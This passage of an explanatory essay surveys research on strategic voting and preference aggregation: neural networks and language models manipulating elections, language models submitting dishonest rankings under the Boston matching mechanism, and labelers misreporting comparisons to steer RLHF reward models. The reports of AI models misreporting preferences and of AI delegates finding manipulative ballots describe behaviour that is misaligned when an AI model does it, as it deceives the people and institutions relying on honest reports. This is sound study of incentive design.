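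| Other voters' totals | Sincere ballot a, b, c, d | False ballot a, d, c, b |
|---|---|---|
| a 10, b 12, c 11, d 9 | b wins | a wins |
| a 8, b 11, c 10, d 13 | b wins on the tie-break | d wins |

In the second case the lie elects the voter's last choice. A different lie would not help, because every ballot that elects a in the first case elects d in the second. The voter has to judge which case is more likely, and more computing power cannot settle that without more information about the other ballots.

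Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, measured how far a manipulator can get with partial information. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks, of 26 different sizes, to cast one ballot in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six options. Each network received the voter's own preferences and one of six kinds of information about the electorate. The 21-voter election from the first section, which C wins under the Schulze method and B under the Borda count, shows how much these differ:

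| Information | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Sincere winner | B or C, depending on the rule |
| Order of first-place votes | A, B, C, D |
| Number of first-place votes | A 8, B 7, C 6, D 0 |
| Head-to-head winners | C beats A, B and D; B beats A and D; D beats A |
| Head-to-head winners, ordered by margin | The same victories, with C over B the narrowest and B over D the widest |
| Exact margins | The same victories, with C ahead of B by 1 vote and B ahead of D by 21 |

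During training, the researchers worked out which ballots were best in each election and adjusted the network to favor them. They measured how much the voter gained from the network's ballots in new elections, as a share of the difference in value between the voter's favorite and least favorite options. If a voter values a at 1, b at 0.6 and c at 0, a lie that changes the winner from b to a scores 0.4, and any lie that produces a worse winner scores below zero. For comparison, the researchers calculated the average gain of an ideal manipulator who sees every ballot and always picks the best response.

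The eight rules included plurality, the Borda count and instant-runoff voting. Most of the others compare options head to head. Minimax elects the option whose worst defeat is the narrowest. Split Cycle removes the narrowest victory from every cycle and elects whatever remains undefeated.

The Borda count was highly manipulable even by networks that knew only which option beats which head to head. Small networks could learn to manipulate it, but only larger ones could learn to manipulate Stable Voting, a refinement of Split Cycle. Black's method was also vulnerable, because it uses the Borda count when no option beats all the others.

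Instant-runoff voting was hard for the networks to manipulate, although an ideal manipulator gains more from it than from some of the other rules. Somebody who sees every ballot can find the large gains, but they are hard to find from a summary. Networks that knew only the sincere winner still achieved 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's gain. Against Minimax and Split Cycle, the two least manipulable rules overall, the same information barely helped the networks and sometimes led them to do worse than honest voting.

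Results also depended on how Holliday and colleagues generated the voters' preferences. When they drew preferences independently at random, or scattered rankings around a common one, large enough networks given only the head-to-head winners learned to profit under all eight rules. When they placed voters and options on a two-dimensional map, with voters preferring nearby options, even the best networks could not profit under Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's method, which repeatedly eliminates options with below-average Borda scores.

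Nanson's method is a direct test of the older defense, because manipulating it is NP-hard when the number of options can grow. The networks learned to manipulate it anyway under the first two ways of generating preferences. The elections had at most six options, so a voter had only 720 rankings at most to choose from.

Knowing the exact margins of head-to-head contests gave the networks little advantage over knowing only the winners, except under the Borda count and Black's method. Knowing the number of first-place votes, which an ordinary opinion poll reports, helped little in six-option elections except under plurality. Adding options widened the gap between the networks and the ideal manipulator.

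The researchers trained and tested these networks on elections generated in the same way, so the networks could learn what a typical electorate looked like, an advantage a real voter would lack. But the networks were tiny by current standards, and each was the only manipulator among honest voters. The rankings of the rules are probably more reliable than any estimate of how much a determined manipulator could gain.

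### Language models as voters

Unlike these networks, a language model doesn't need to be trained for a particular voting rule. Someone can describe the election in ordinary words and ask for a ballot. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for measuring how well this works.

The benchmark consists of 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five options. They are split evenly among plurality, the Borda count, approval voting, instant-runoff voting and a Copeland rule that counts head-to-head victories. The prompt gives the model its true ranking, the other four ballots, the counting rule and the tie-breaking order. A separate program, called the oracle, tries every ballot the model could cast to check whether a false one would produce a result the model prefers to the honest result. By design, this is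 possible in exactly 300 of the elections.

Each election comes with four framings. In the first, the model is told to submit a ballot that follows its true preferences. In the second, it is told to get the best winner it can with any valid ballot. The "civic" framing includes a reminder that honest voting matters, and the "expert" framing casts the model as a specialist in voting theory. Comparing the four should help show whether a model that doesn't manipulate is unwilling or unable to do so.

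Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues planned to collect 9,600 responses from four models, but their paper reports no language-model results. It reports baselines for judging such results. A voter who is always sincere finds none of the profitable lies, and the oracle finds them all. A voter who picks a valid ballot at random finds one in 22% of the elections where one exists, with large differences between rules:

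| Rule | Chance that a random ballot pays, where lying can pay |
|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 29.9% |
| Plurality | 26.9% |
| Copeland | 21.7% |
| Approval voting | 18.7% |
| Borda count | 12.8% |

Profitable false ballots are rarest under the Borda count, even though it has a simple shortcut and Holliday's networks easily learned to exploit it. Rare ballots can still be easy to find if the manipulator knows which kind to try. A score of 25% therefore shows more skill under the Borda count than under instant-runoff voting, where random guessing would score higher.

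The benchmark counts any ballot that differs from the true ranking as an attempted manipulation, even under plurality, where only the first choice matters. A model that misorders only its lower choices has no effect on the result, but the benchmark would record a "false manipulation" if no profitable lie existed.

A model that scores poorly could still do harm if it can run code. The oracle is a short program that tries at most 120 ballots, and a software agent could run it instead of reasoning through the count in words.

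### When models lie about their preferences

Matching mechanisms provide some evidence of what language models do in a related setting. These mechanisms assign people to places, such as students to schools, using rankings that the people submit. Some are strategyproof for applicants, which is possible because each applicant cares only about their own place. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had language models submit rankings in markets with five applicants and five places. The models knew everyone's preferences. The prompts explained each procedure without naming it or saying whether honest ranking was the best strategy.

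The Boston mechanism rewards dishonest rankings. Each school admits students who ranked it first before considering anyone else, and those admissions are final. A student with little chance at a popular school does better by ranking a more realistic one first, because the realistic school may be full by the time the popular one rejects them. Deferred acceptance avoids this by making every acceptance provisional until the end. A student rejected by their first choice can still displace someone at their second, so ranking schools honestly doesn't put them at a disadvantage.

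The models submitted honest rankings nearly all the time under deferred acceptance, and much less often under the Boston mechanism, where lying can get an agent a better place. In the Boston markets that Hoshino and colleagues examined, the agents that lied usually got a place they liked better than the one they would have got if every agent had been honest, or the same place.

They were also more honest than people under the mechanisms for which the study makes a comparison:

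| Mechanism | Strategyproof for applicants | Honest rankings, models | Honest rankings, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | about 70% |

Under random serial dictatorship, applicants choose in a random order. The efficiency-adjusted version of deferred acceptance overrides some priorities to get applicants better places, which means it is no longer fully strategyproof. The models and the human subjects faced the same preferences and instructions under this version and under ordinary deferred acceptance. The comparison for random serial dictatorship is less direct, because the human figures come from experiments with different instructions.

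The models still made mistakes. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, their lies often left them worse off. In top trading cycles, applicants in effect swap their priorities. This mechanism is strategyproof, so no lie could have helped the models, but one of the two was honest only about 70–90% of the time. The models also lied somewhat more when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, even though the problem was identical. Some of the good play may have come from memory, because the models' reasoning sometimes named mechanisms and mentioned dominant strategies.

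The two models were GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. We can't infer from either result how a newer or stronger model would behave.

### Being able to strategize and choosing to

*Truthful AI Advisors*, by Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), includes newer models but studies advice instead of ballots. In its setup, an adviser sees a number ω between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a client, who then chooses a number a. The client wants a to equal ω, while the adviser wants a to equal ω + b, where b is the adviser's bias. The adviser loses more the further a is from ω + b.

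If the client took every message at face value, the adviser would exaggerate. A client who expects exaggeration will correct for it, which gives the adviser a reason to exaggerate further. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that when each side responds to the other's strategy this way, only vague messages are credible. With a bias of 0.12, the adviser can credibly reveal only whether ω is above or below 0.26. With a bias of 0.01, the adviser can credibly reveal which of up to seven intervals contains ω.

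The study put eight models in the adviser's position, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and collected 39,569 responses. By default, the models typically announced ω + b, so a client who knows they do this can subtract b to recover ω. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

When the researchers then told the models how many intervals the theory predicts, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20–99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models were able to strategize but not inclined to.

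The evidence for ability is strongest for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the hint gave a mathematically impossible number of intervals, Gemini sometimes ignored it and stated the correct intervals. GPT-5.5 followed the false hint, so it may only have been applying a formula to whatever number it received.

The evidence about inclination is weaker, as the researchers acknowledge. The client in their experiment was a statistical procedure that learned how to interpret the adviser's messages, and an adviser gains nothing by being vague with such a client. Models that switched to the theoretical strategy after the hint usually got lower payoffs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an adviser would decline a strategy that raised its payoff. In the Boston markets, where lying could benefit the models, they lied without any hint.

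The two studies used different models and different tasks, so they don't establish a general rule. Neither measured how well a leading 2026 model can manipulate a vote, and extrapolating from GPT-5.2 or small neural networks would be guesswork.

### The protection that remains

Whatever those tests show, there is a case against relying on computational difficulty. When a vote has five options and the other ballots are known, finding the best false ballot takes 120 counts, which any computer could do long before language models existed. An AI delegate lets a voter find that ballot without understanding the counting rule, writing a program or spending an evening on the problem. This largely removes the effort that used to discourage most people from manipulating a small vote.

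Lack of information is a better barrier, because a delegate cannot overcome it with more computation. In the eight-voter election, the manipulator would need to know roughly how many points d had, which it could not work out from the Borda count's rules alone. Organizers can limit what delegates know by keeping ballots secret until voting closes and not publishing running totals, especially head-to-head results. Those results were enough for Holliday's networks to profit under every rule in two of the three kinds of electorate. Organizers can also choose a rule such as Minimax or Split Cycle, under which partial information helps a manipulator less.

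Secrecy gives only limited protection against manipulation, since delegates can estimate other people's preferences from past votes or public statements, and a company that runs delegates for many voters may already hold many of the ballots. Secrecy also keeps preferences from the voters who, Dowding and van Hees hope, would use them to find a compromise.

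## Strategic feedback in the training of language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works like an election in which the options are the answers a language model could give.

After labelers compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, which still act as votes on how it should answer.

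### From comparisons to scores

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. If answers a and b have scores u(a) and u(b), the model assumes that a labeler prefers a with probability

exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by two points wins 88%. The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the labelers' actual choices most probable.

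Standard reward model training treats disagreement between labelers as noise around one shared set of scores. But labelers also disagree because they want different things, and the reward model receives no information about who made which comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context and proves that when it affects the comparisons, the fitted scores rank the answers by the Borda count.

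The five-voter election from the first section shows how this happens. Suppose five labelers compare three answers to one prompt. Three rank them a, b, c, and two rank them b, c, a.

| Answer | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

Only the differences between scores matter, so c can have a score of 0. The averages are the Borda points in another form, since b earned 7 of a possible 10 points, a earned 6 and c earned 2.

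The scores follow the averages because of how the fitting works. If the scores predict too few wins for an answer, raising its score improves the fit, and if they predict too many, lowering it does. The best fit is therefore the one in which every answer's predicted average equals its actual average:

sum over b of P(a beats b, as predicted) = sum over b of P(a beats b, as observed).

An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted average, so it must also have a higher actual average. In this example, the fitted model predicts that b will beat a 58% of the time, even though only 40% of the labelers prefer b. This error is offset by the model's prediction that b will beat c only 82% of the time.

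Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that labelers have an incentive to misreport, as voters do under the Borda count. If one of the three labelers who like a best falsely says that c is better than b, b's average falls to 60%, level with a. If two of them give this one false answer, which doesn't involve a, b falls to 50% and a has the highest score.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. A real labeler sees a small sample of pairs and usually won't know which answer is the main rival to the one they like. With 1,000 labelers, one false comparison of b and c would change b's win rate against c by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the incentive to misreport matters most for groups that act together.

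### The problem with ignoring strength of preference

Even honest comparisons can lead to a bad result, because they don't record how much a labeler cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less.

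Suppose that 80 users each lose one unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and 20 users each gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant produces a net benefit of 320 units, but users prefer the answer that omits it by 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can always rank answers by average benefit using only anonymous comparisons, however many it receives.

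One response is to estimate each labeler's preferences separately, including their strength, but labelers can then exaggerate their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines two methods meant to accommodate labelers with different preferences and finds that neither is strategyproof.

In this setup, every answer has a list of measurable features, and each labeler gives each feature a weight. An answer's value to a labeler, called its reward, is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the labeler's weight for that feature. An honest labeler picks one answer over another with the probability that the Bradley–Terry model calculates from the two answers' rewards. A strategic labeler chooses as if their weights were different, to get a trained model whose answers they like better. Social welfare is the average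 reward across labelers.

The first method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each labeler's weights and chooses the answers with the highest average reward, using cautious estimates where data are scarce. The second, MaxMin-RLHF, chooses the answers that are best for the worst-off labeler.

Suppose the features are concision and warmth. Answer a scores 0.5 on both, while answer b scores 0.75 on concision and 0 on warmth. One labeler cares only about concision and the other only about warmth. If both labelers report honestly, the average reward is 0.5 for a and 0.375 for b, so Pessimistic Social Welfare selects a.

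Now suppose the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like concision. Answer a now appears worthless to them, and its average falls to 0.25. The method chooses b, and the first labeler gets a reward of 0.75 instead of 0.5. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF if the second labeler gives both features a weight of one half. Answer a is then better for the worst-off labeler when both labelers are honest, but the lie makes it look worthless to the first labeler, so the method chooses b.

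### How one labeler can ruin the result

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that a single strategic labeler can do almost unlimited damage under Pessimistic Social Welfare. Here is their construction with ten labelers and three features:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer b | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |
| True weights of nine labelers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
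| True weights of the tenth | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weights the tenth reports | 0 | 0 | 9 |

None of the labelers care about feature 3. With honest reports, a has an average reward of about 0.9 and b has 0.001. But when the tenth labeler claims to care enormously about feature 3, b's reported average rises just above a's and the method chooses b. True social welfare falls from about 0.9 to 0.001, and the tenth labeler gains 0.01.

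A labeler can't enter a weight of 9 directly, but they can imitate one by choosing very consistently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a weight of 1 on a feature chooses the answer with one more unit of it 73% of the time, while someone with a weight of 9 does so more than 99.9% of the time. The tenth labeler therefore only has to choose the answer with more of feature 3 almost every time.

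The damage depends on one labeler's weights being much larger than everybody else's. If the developer rescaled each labeler's weights to the same overall size, the tenth labeler could not outweigh the other nine. But some lies would still work. In the example with concision and warmth, b would still beat a after the false report, by an average of 0.265 to 0.25.

Ordinary RLHF differs from both methods because it pools everyone's comparisons and never estimates how strongly an individual feels. A labeler therefore can't gain extra weight by exaggerating the way the tenth labeler did, but they can still mark down a rival answer as they would under the Borda count.

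### What strategyproofness would cost

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved a limit on how well any strategyproof method can serve labelers. With k labelers, the average reward under such a method is, in the worst case, at least (k − 1)/k below the best possible, on a scale where the best possible is about 1. The method also achieves at most 1/k of the best possible social welfare in the worst case. With ten labelers, the worst-case loss is at least 0.9, and the method achieves at most 10% of the best possible welfare.

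The proof connects RLHF to voting by treating each option in an election, however many there are, as a possible answer to a single prompt. It gives each answer a feature that no other answer has, so a labeler's weight on that feature is the answer's value to them. Labelers can therefore value the answers in any way.

The next step is to turn each voter's ranking into rewards. The first choice is worth 1, the second slightly less than 1, and the rest almost nothing, with tiny differences to preserve their order. The RLHF method then runs on these rewards, and the answer it chooses wins the election.

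If no labeler can gain by misreporting their rewards, no voter can gain by submitting a false ranking, so this procedure is a strategyproof voting rule. If it also involves no chance, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that either one labeler is a dictator or at most two answers can ever win.

Both possibilities can go badly with ten labelers:

- **A dictator.** Suppose the dictator ranks x first and y second, and the other nine rank y first and x last. The method chooses x, which has an average reward of about 0.1. Answer y would have given nearly 1.
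- **Two possible winners.** Suppose all ten labelers agree on their first and second choices, and neither can win. The method has to choose an answer that is worth almost nothing to anybody.

This limit applies to what a strategyproof method can guarantee in the worst case. Such a method might still do well on most real prompts, where labelers' preferences are less sharply opposed. But more data cannot remove the worst case, because the argument holds even when the method has everyone's exact reported rewards.

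### When the trained model answers at random

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the proof also has to cover methods whose results involve chance. Kleine Buening and colleagues use an election in which each labeler has a different favorite but all share the same second choice. With ten labelers, each favorite has an average reward of about 0.1, and the shared second choice has an average reward of nearly 1. A random dictatorship never picks the shared second choice, so its average reward is only about 0.1.

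They cite Gibbard's 1978 theorem to show that every strategyproof rule does this badly, and say it leaves only mixtures of dictatorships and rules restricted to two options. However, the theorem about rankings is from Gibbard's 1977 paper, and it also allows rules that depend on only one voter's ranking but don't always elect that voter's favorite.

*Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) gives the example of a rule that elects each of one voter's top two options with probability one half. The voter can't gain by lying, because a false ranking either leaves the same two options on top or replaces at least one of them with something worse. If we draw one of the ten labelers and apply this rule to their ranking, it elects the shared second choice half the time. The average reward is then about 0.55, so the election in the proof doesn't establish the limit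 of 0.1.

A different election does establish it for methods that use only rankings. Suppose each of ten labelers likes 100 answers almost equally, and their lists share only one answer, which everyone ranks 100th. A strategyproof rule that uses one labeler's ranking and treats all answers alike can never give a lower-ranked answer a better chance than a higher-ranked one, so it chooses the shared answer at most 1% of the time. The average reward is therefore at most about 0.11, and longer lists bring this limit closer to 0.1. Mixing in rules that are restricted to two answers doesn't help when there are enough possible answers.

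The argument still has a gap for methods that use the strength of preferences. The 1977 theorem covers rules under which a voter can never gain by submitting a false ranking, whatever rewards produced the true one. Kleine Buening's reduction ensures this only for the particular rewards it assigns. The difference can matter when a rule uses chance, because a voter's best choice may then depend on how much better one answer is than another. When a rule doesn't use chance, a ranking is enough to tell which of two results the voter prefers.

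Gibbard's 1978 theorem doesn't cover this setup, because it requires each participant to have a finite number of strategies, and a labeler here can choose from infinitely many sets of weights. In 2013, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen noted that nobody had characterized the strategyproof rules that use scores. The only result they proved for all strategyproof rules, including those that use scores, is that none can guarantee 94% of the best social welfare when each voter's values run from 0 to 1. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, still call the characterization a long-standing open problem.

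The 1/k limit therefore holds for deterministic methods and for randomized methods that use only rankings. It may well hold for randomized methods that also use the strength of preferences, but this argument doesn't prove it.

### How chance can make honesty pay

Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that ordinary pooled RLHF can be strategyproof under certain conditions. Suppose the trained model chooses between two answers, picking each with the probability its fitted scores predict. They proved that, on average, labelers then get the same benefit as if the model picked a labeler at random for each question and followed that person's choice.

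In the five-labeler example, suppose the model faces each of the three pairs equally often. Its overall chance of giving each answer is then proportional to the answer's Borda points:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest labels | 6/15 | 7/15 | 2/15 |
| One of the three falsely prefers c to b | 6/15 | 6/15 | 3/15 |

The lie that helped *a* catch up with *b* now hurts the person who tells it, because it moves one fifteenth of the probability from their second choice to their last without making *a* any more likely. This fits Gibbard's 1977 theorem, since choosing in proportion to Borda points is equivalent to drawing a voter and then drawing a place on their ballot, with higher places more likely. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017) lists such randomized scoring rules among the strategyproof ones.

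The result assumes that the questions the model faces in use resemble those in training, that labelers' preferences fit the features, and that labelers always choose the answer they prefer. If honest labelers are sometimes inconsistent, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, a labeler can gain influence by answering more consistently than their real preferences would lead them to.

Most importantly, the model must choose in proportion to the labelers' choices instead of always choosing the answer with the highest score. The third step of RLHF works against this by training the model to produce answers with high scores. The further a developer takes this training, the closer the system comes to electing the Borda winner every time, and the more a labeler can gain from a false label. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that this step can also amplify whatever bias the reward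 model has learned.

Following a random labeler is strategyproof, but Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that it can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare when a few people care intensely about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite, as in the Pell Grant example. They then estimated the loss using data on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the last from 2,387 labelers. In these four datasets, the method lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare. This is some evidence that the worst cases are unusual, although the calculation assumes that the recorded choices were honest.

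### Who has a reason to lie

All these results assume that labelers care how the trained model behaves, but many probably don't care much. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* reports that RLHF labels in practice come from paid workers in managed production systems, often crowdworkers or contractors. Someone paid to compare answers to questions they would never ask has little to gain from changing how a model answers them. They may have more reason to work quickly than to figure out how to misreport their preferences to get the outcome they favor.

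There is better evidence for careless answers than for strategic ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels don't express a real preference. People sometimes answer without having an opinion, form one on the spot from cues in the question, or interpret the same question differently. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent labelers from RLHF data, the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

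The inconsistent labelers had decided the result on those prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency leaned systematically in particular directions, so it wouldn't average out. This suggests that a modest group of strategic labelers could decide close cases, although it doesn't show that anyone was lying. It also suggests that a developer who looked only for unusual labels might have trouble telling strategic labelers from careless ones, and a careful manipulator might even look more consistent than an honest labeler.

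Some paid labelers may still care about the outcome. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that labelers can be ideologically motivated, and that how a platform hires them affects whose preferences the developer observes. A labeler with strong political views may have no personal use for a model but still want it to favor those views when millions of other people ask it about politics.

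Users who rate a deployed model have more obvious reasons to manipulate it. A company could benefit if a chatbot recommended its products, and a political group could benefit if the chatbot repeated its claims. Developers also have less control over users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that developers can't rely on contracts, performance tests or questions with known answers when ratings come from anonymous members of the public. The paper proposes occasionally showing users answers from two models, one known to be better, and checking which they prefer. This could catch careless users, but someone who wanted to promote one product could pass by judging honestly on every other topic.

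The case that people will give strategic feedback rests mostly on motive and opportunity. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer the incentive from the theory of the Borda count. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labelers might misreport to promote narratives they favor, but they present this as a possibility rather than something observed. Neither argument shows how often labelers or users try to steer a model, or how often they succeed.

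An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues does give some idea of how much a large group can change. Labelers had judged half the comparisons in the dataset by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

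| Comparisons used in training | Share of jailbreak prompts for which the harmful answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% |
| Both | 25.1% |

These labelers were following instructions, and each group supplied half the data. A group of manipulators would usually be much smaller. But the experiment shows that labelers who apply their own standard can change how a reward model treats dangerous requests, even when the developer never learns that the standards differed.

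### Strategic labelers and saboteurs

A strategic labeler lies to get a model they prefer and will stop if lying no longer helps, whereas a saboteur wants to damage the model and may flip every label they can. Researchers usually study sabotage separately, as a problem of corrupted data. For example, *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin et al., 2024) presents a training method that makes the learned rewards less sensitive to several kinds of corruption in the labels.

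Corrupted labels and strategic misreporting need different defenses. Methods that resist corruption generally assume that only a limited share of the labels are bad, which may not be true if the training method gives every labeler a reason to misreport. Strategyproof methods remove the reason to lie, and Kleine Buening and colleagues use a median to build one that is approximately strategyproof. But removing that reason has no effect on labelers who aren't trying to get answers they like.

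A strategyproof method also takes people's preferences as they are. If someone wants a chatbot to give dangerous instructions, they are being honest when they label those instructions as the better answer, and the method will count their label like anyone else's. To keep such preferences out of a model, a developer has to decide whose feedback to accept or which answers to rule out in advance.

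## Training methods designed to make honest feedback pay

No strategyproof way of training a model on several people's feedback can guarantee good results for every possible set of preferences. Researchers have therefore proposed methods that work only under certain conditions, or that limit, but do not eliminate, what a labeler can gain by lying.

### Taking the median of labelers' preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median, which is strategyproof when people with single-peaked preferences choose a point on a line. As before, each labeler gives a weight to each feature of an answer, such as concision or warmth. The method has four steps:

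1. Fit a separate set of weights to each labeler's comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Work out a margin of error for each labeler. This gives a region, called a confidence set, that very probably contains the weights behind the labeler's choices.
3. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights. Since each labeler's weights could lie anywhere in their region, this gives a range of possible medians.
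4. Score each model the developer could train by its reward under the least favorable medians in that range, and choose the model with the highest score.

The guarantee also assumes that the possible models, plotted by the average amount of each feature in their answers, fill a box. Any achievable level of concision, for example, can then be combined with any achievable level of warmth. The best model therefore has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one.

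In a box, only the sign of each median matters. If a labeler likes warmth and the median weight on warmth is positive, they already get as much warmth as possible. If the median is negative, exaggerating their preference can't make it positive, because their own weight is already above zero. Pretending to dislike warmth could only reduce the amount they get.

Without the box, a labeler can lie about one feature to get more of another. Suppose the model can give only the two answers from the earlier example. Answer a scores 0.5 on both features, and answer b scores 0.75 on concision and 0 on warmth. For simplicity, suppose also that the developer can estimate weights perfectly.

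| | Weight on concision | Weight on warmth | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labeler | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Second labeler | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Third labeler | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| Median, all honest | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| Median, first labeler reports 0 for warmth | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.525 |

The method chooses a if everyone is honest, but the first labeler can get b by hiding that they like warmth. If the developer could offer full concision and full warmth together, this labeler would have no reason to lie. The box is a demanding assumption because real answers often involve trade-offs, such as a short answer having less room for explanation.

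Even with the box, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer has to estimate weights from a limited number of comparisons. A labeler who slightly likes warmth might, by chance, make choices that suggest the opposite, and could reduce this risk by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gain from misreporting is at most

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

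where n is the number of comparisons each labeler makes, d is the number of features, k is the number of labelers and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The term κ is large if a labeler's comparisons reveal little about some of the models the developer might end up choosing. Labelers can't influence κ, because it depends on which pairs they see and not on how they answer. If κ stays the same, four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

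The researchers also bound how far the chosen model falls short of the best possible average reward. One part of the bound comes from using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k. The other part, from estimation error, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n but grows with k. A developer with ten times as many labelers therefore needs at least a hundred times as many comparisons from each to keep this part from growing.

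The first part of the bound relies on the median approaching the average as the number of labelers grows. That holds if preferences are spread symmetrically, but not in the Pell Grant example, where 80 users each lose one unit and 20 each gain 20. The median weight on mentioning the grant is −1 and the average is +3.2, so the method would leave out any mention of the grant. Adding more users in the same proportions would not change this. The example contradicts the published proof, in which the bound also covers lopsided preferences.

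### Charging labelers for their influence

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism does better on the Pell Grant example because it counts how strongly people feel. Mentioning the grant brings 400 units of benefit and 80 of loss, so the chatbot mentions it. One of the 80 users who each lose 1 unit could prevent this by claiming to lose more than 321. But that user would then owe 321 units, the net loss to everyone else, to avoid a loss of 1.

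The standard VCG mechanism requires people to state how much money every outcome is worth to them. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) ask people to compare outcomes instead. They study how to allocate resources, not how to train language models. In their main example, a grid operator pays households to change when they use electricity. A household may not be able to put a price on a delay, but it can say which of two schedules it prefers.

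The operator asks each household K questions, chosen to be as informative as possible, and estimates its costs using the Bradley–Terry model. It then selects the plan with the lowest estimated total cost and pays each household

(the others' lowest possible total cost without this household) − (the others' total cost under the chosen plan).

Suppose one household has to delay its laundry, which would cost Ann 2, Ben 5 and Cara 6. Ann gets the job. Without her, Ben would do it at a cost of 5, so she saves the others 5 and receives that amount. Exaggerating her cost would not increase her payment, and she would lose the job if she claimed more than 5.

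The formula in the paper takes the others' lowest cost over all feasible plans, including those in which Ann does the job. Read literally, it would pay her nothing for a task that costs her 2. But Landolt and colleagues also state that honest households do not lose out, apart from estimation error, which requires leaving the household out of the comparison, as in the example.

The most a household can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K. The same limit applies to an honest household's losses from estimation error. However, the operator must already know how consistently each household chooses. Otherwise it can't tell a household with high costs from one that answers very consistently, and it will pay the wrong amounts. Landolt and colleagues tested the method in a simulated electricity market.

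Payments would be awkward in language model training because developers normally pay labelers, while this mechanism would charge some of them for changing the result. It would also have its usual weaknesses, which are that people with little money get less influence and that groups can gain by coordinating their lies. Kleine Buening and colleagues say financial incentives are often impractical, and they designed their median method to work without them.

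### Giving accurate workers more influence

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, reward honest workers with influence over the training data. Suppose a navigation company wants a language model to describe traffic correctly. It shows drivers two possible answers about whether a road is congested, and each driver reports the probability that the first is right. The company averages these reports, giving some drivers more weight than others, and trains the model on the averages. Later it checks the truth against data from road sensors and multiplies each driver's weight by

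1 − α × (report − truth)²,

where the truth is 1 or 0 and α is a small positive number. If there are several questions, it uses the average squared error. Every driver's weight falls over time, but the weights of accurate drivers fall more slowly, so their relative influence grows.

The squared error makes honesty the best policy. If a driver believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected squared error is

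p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

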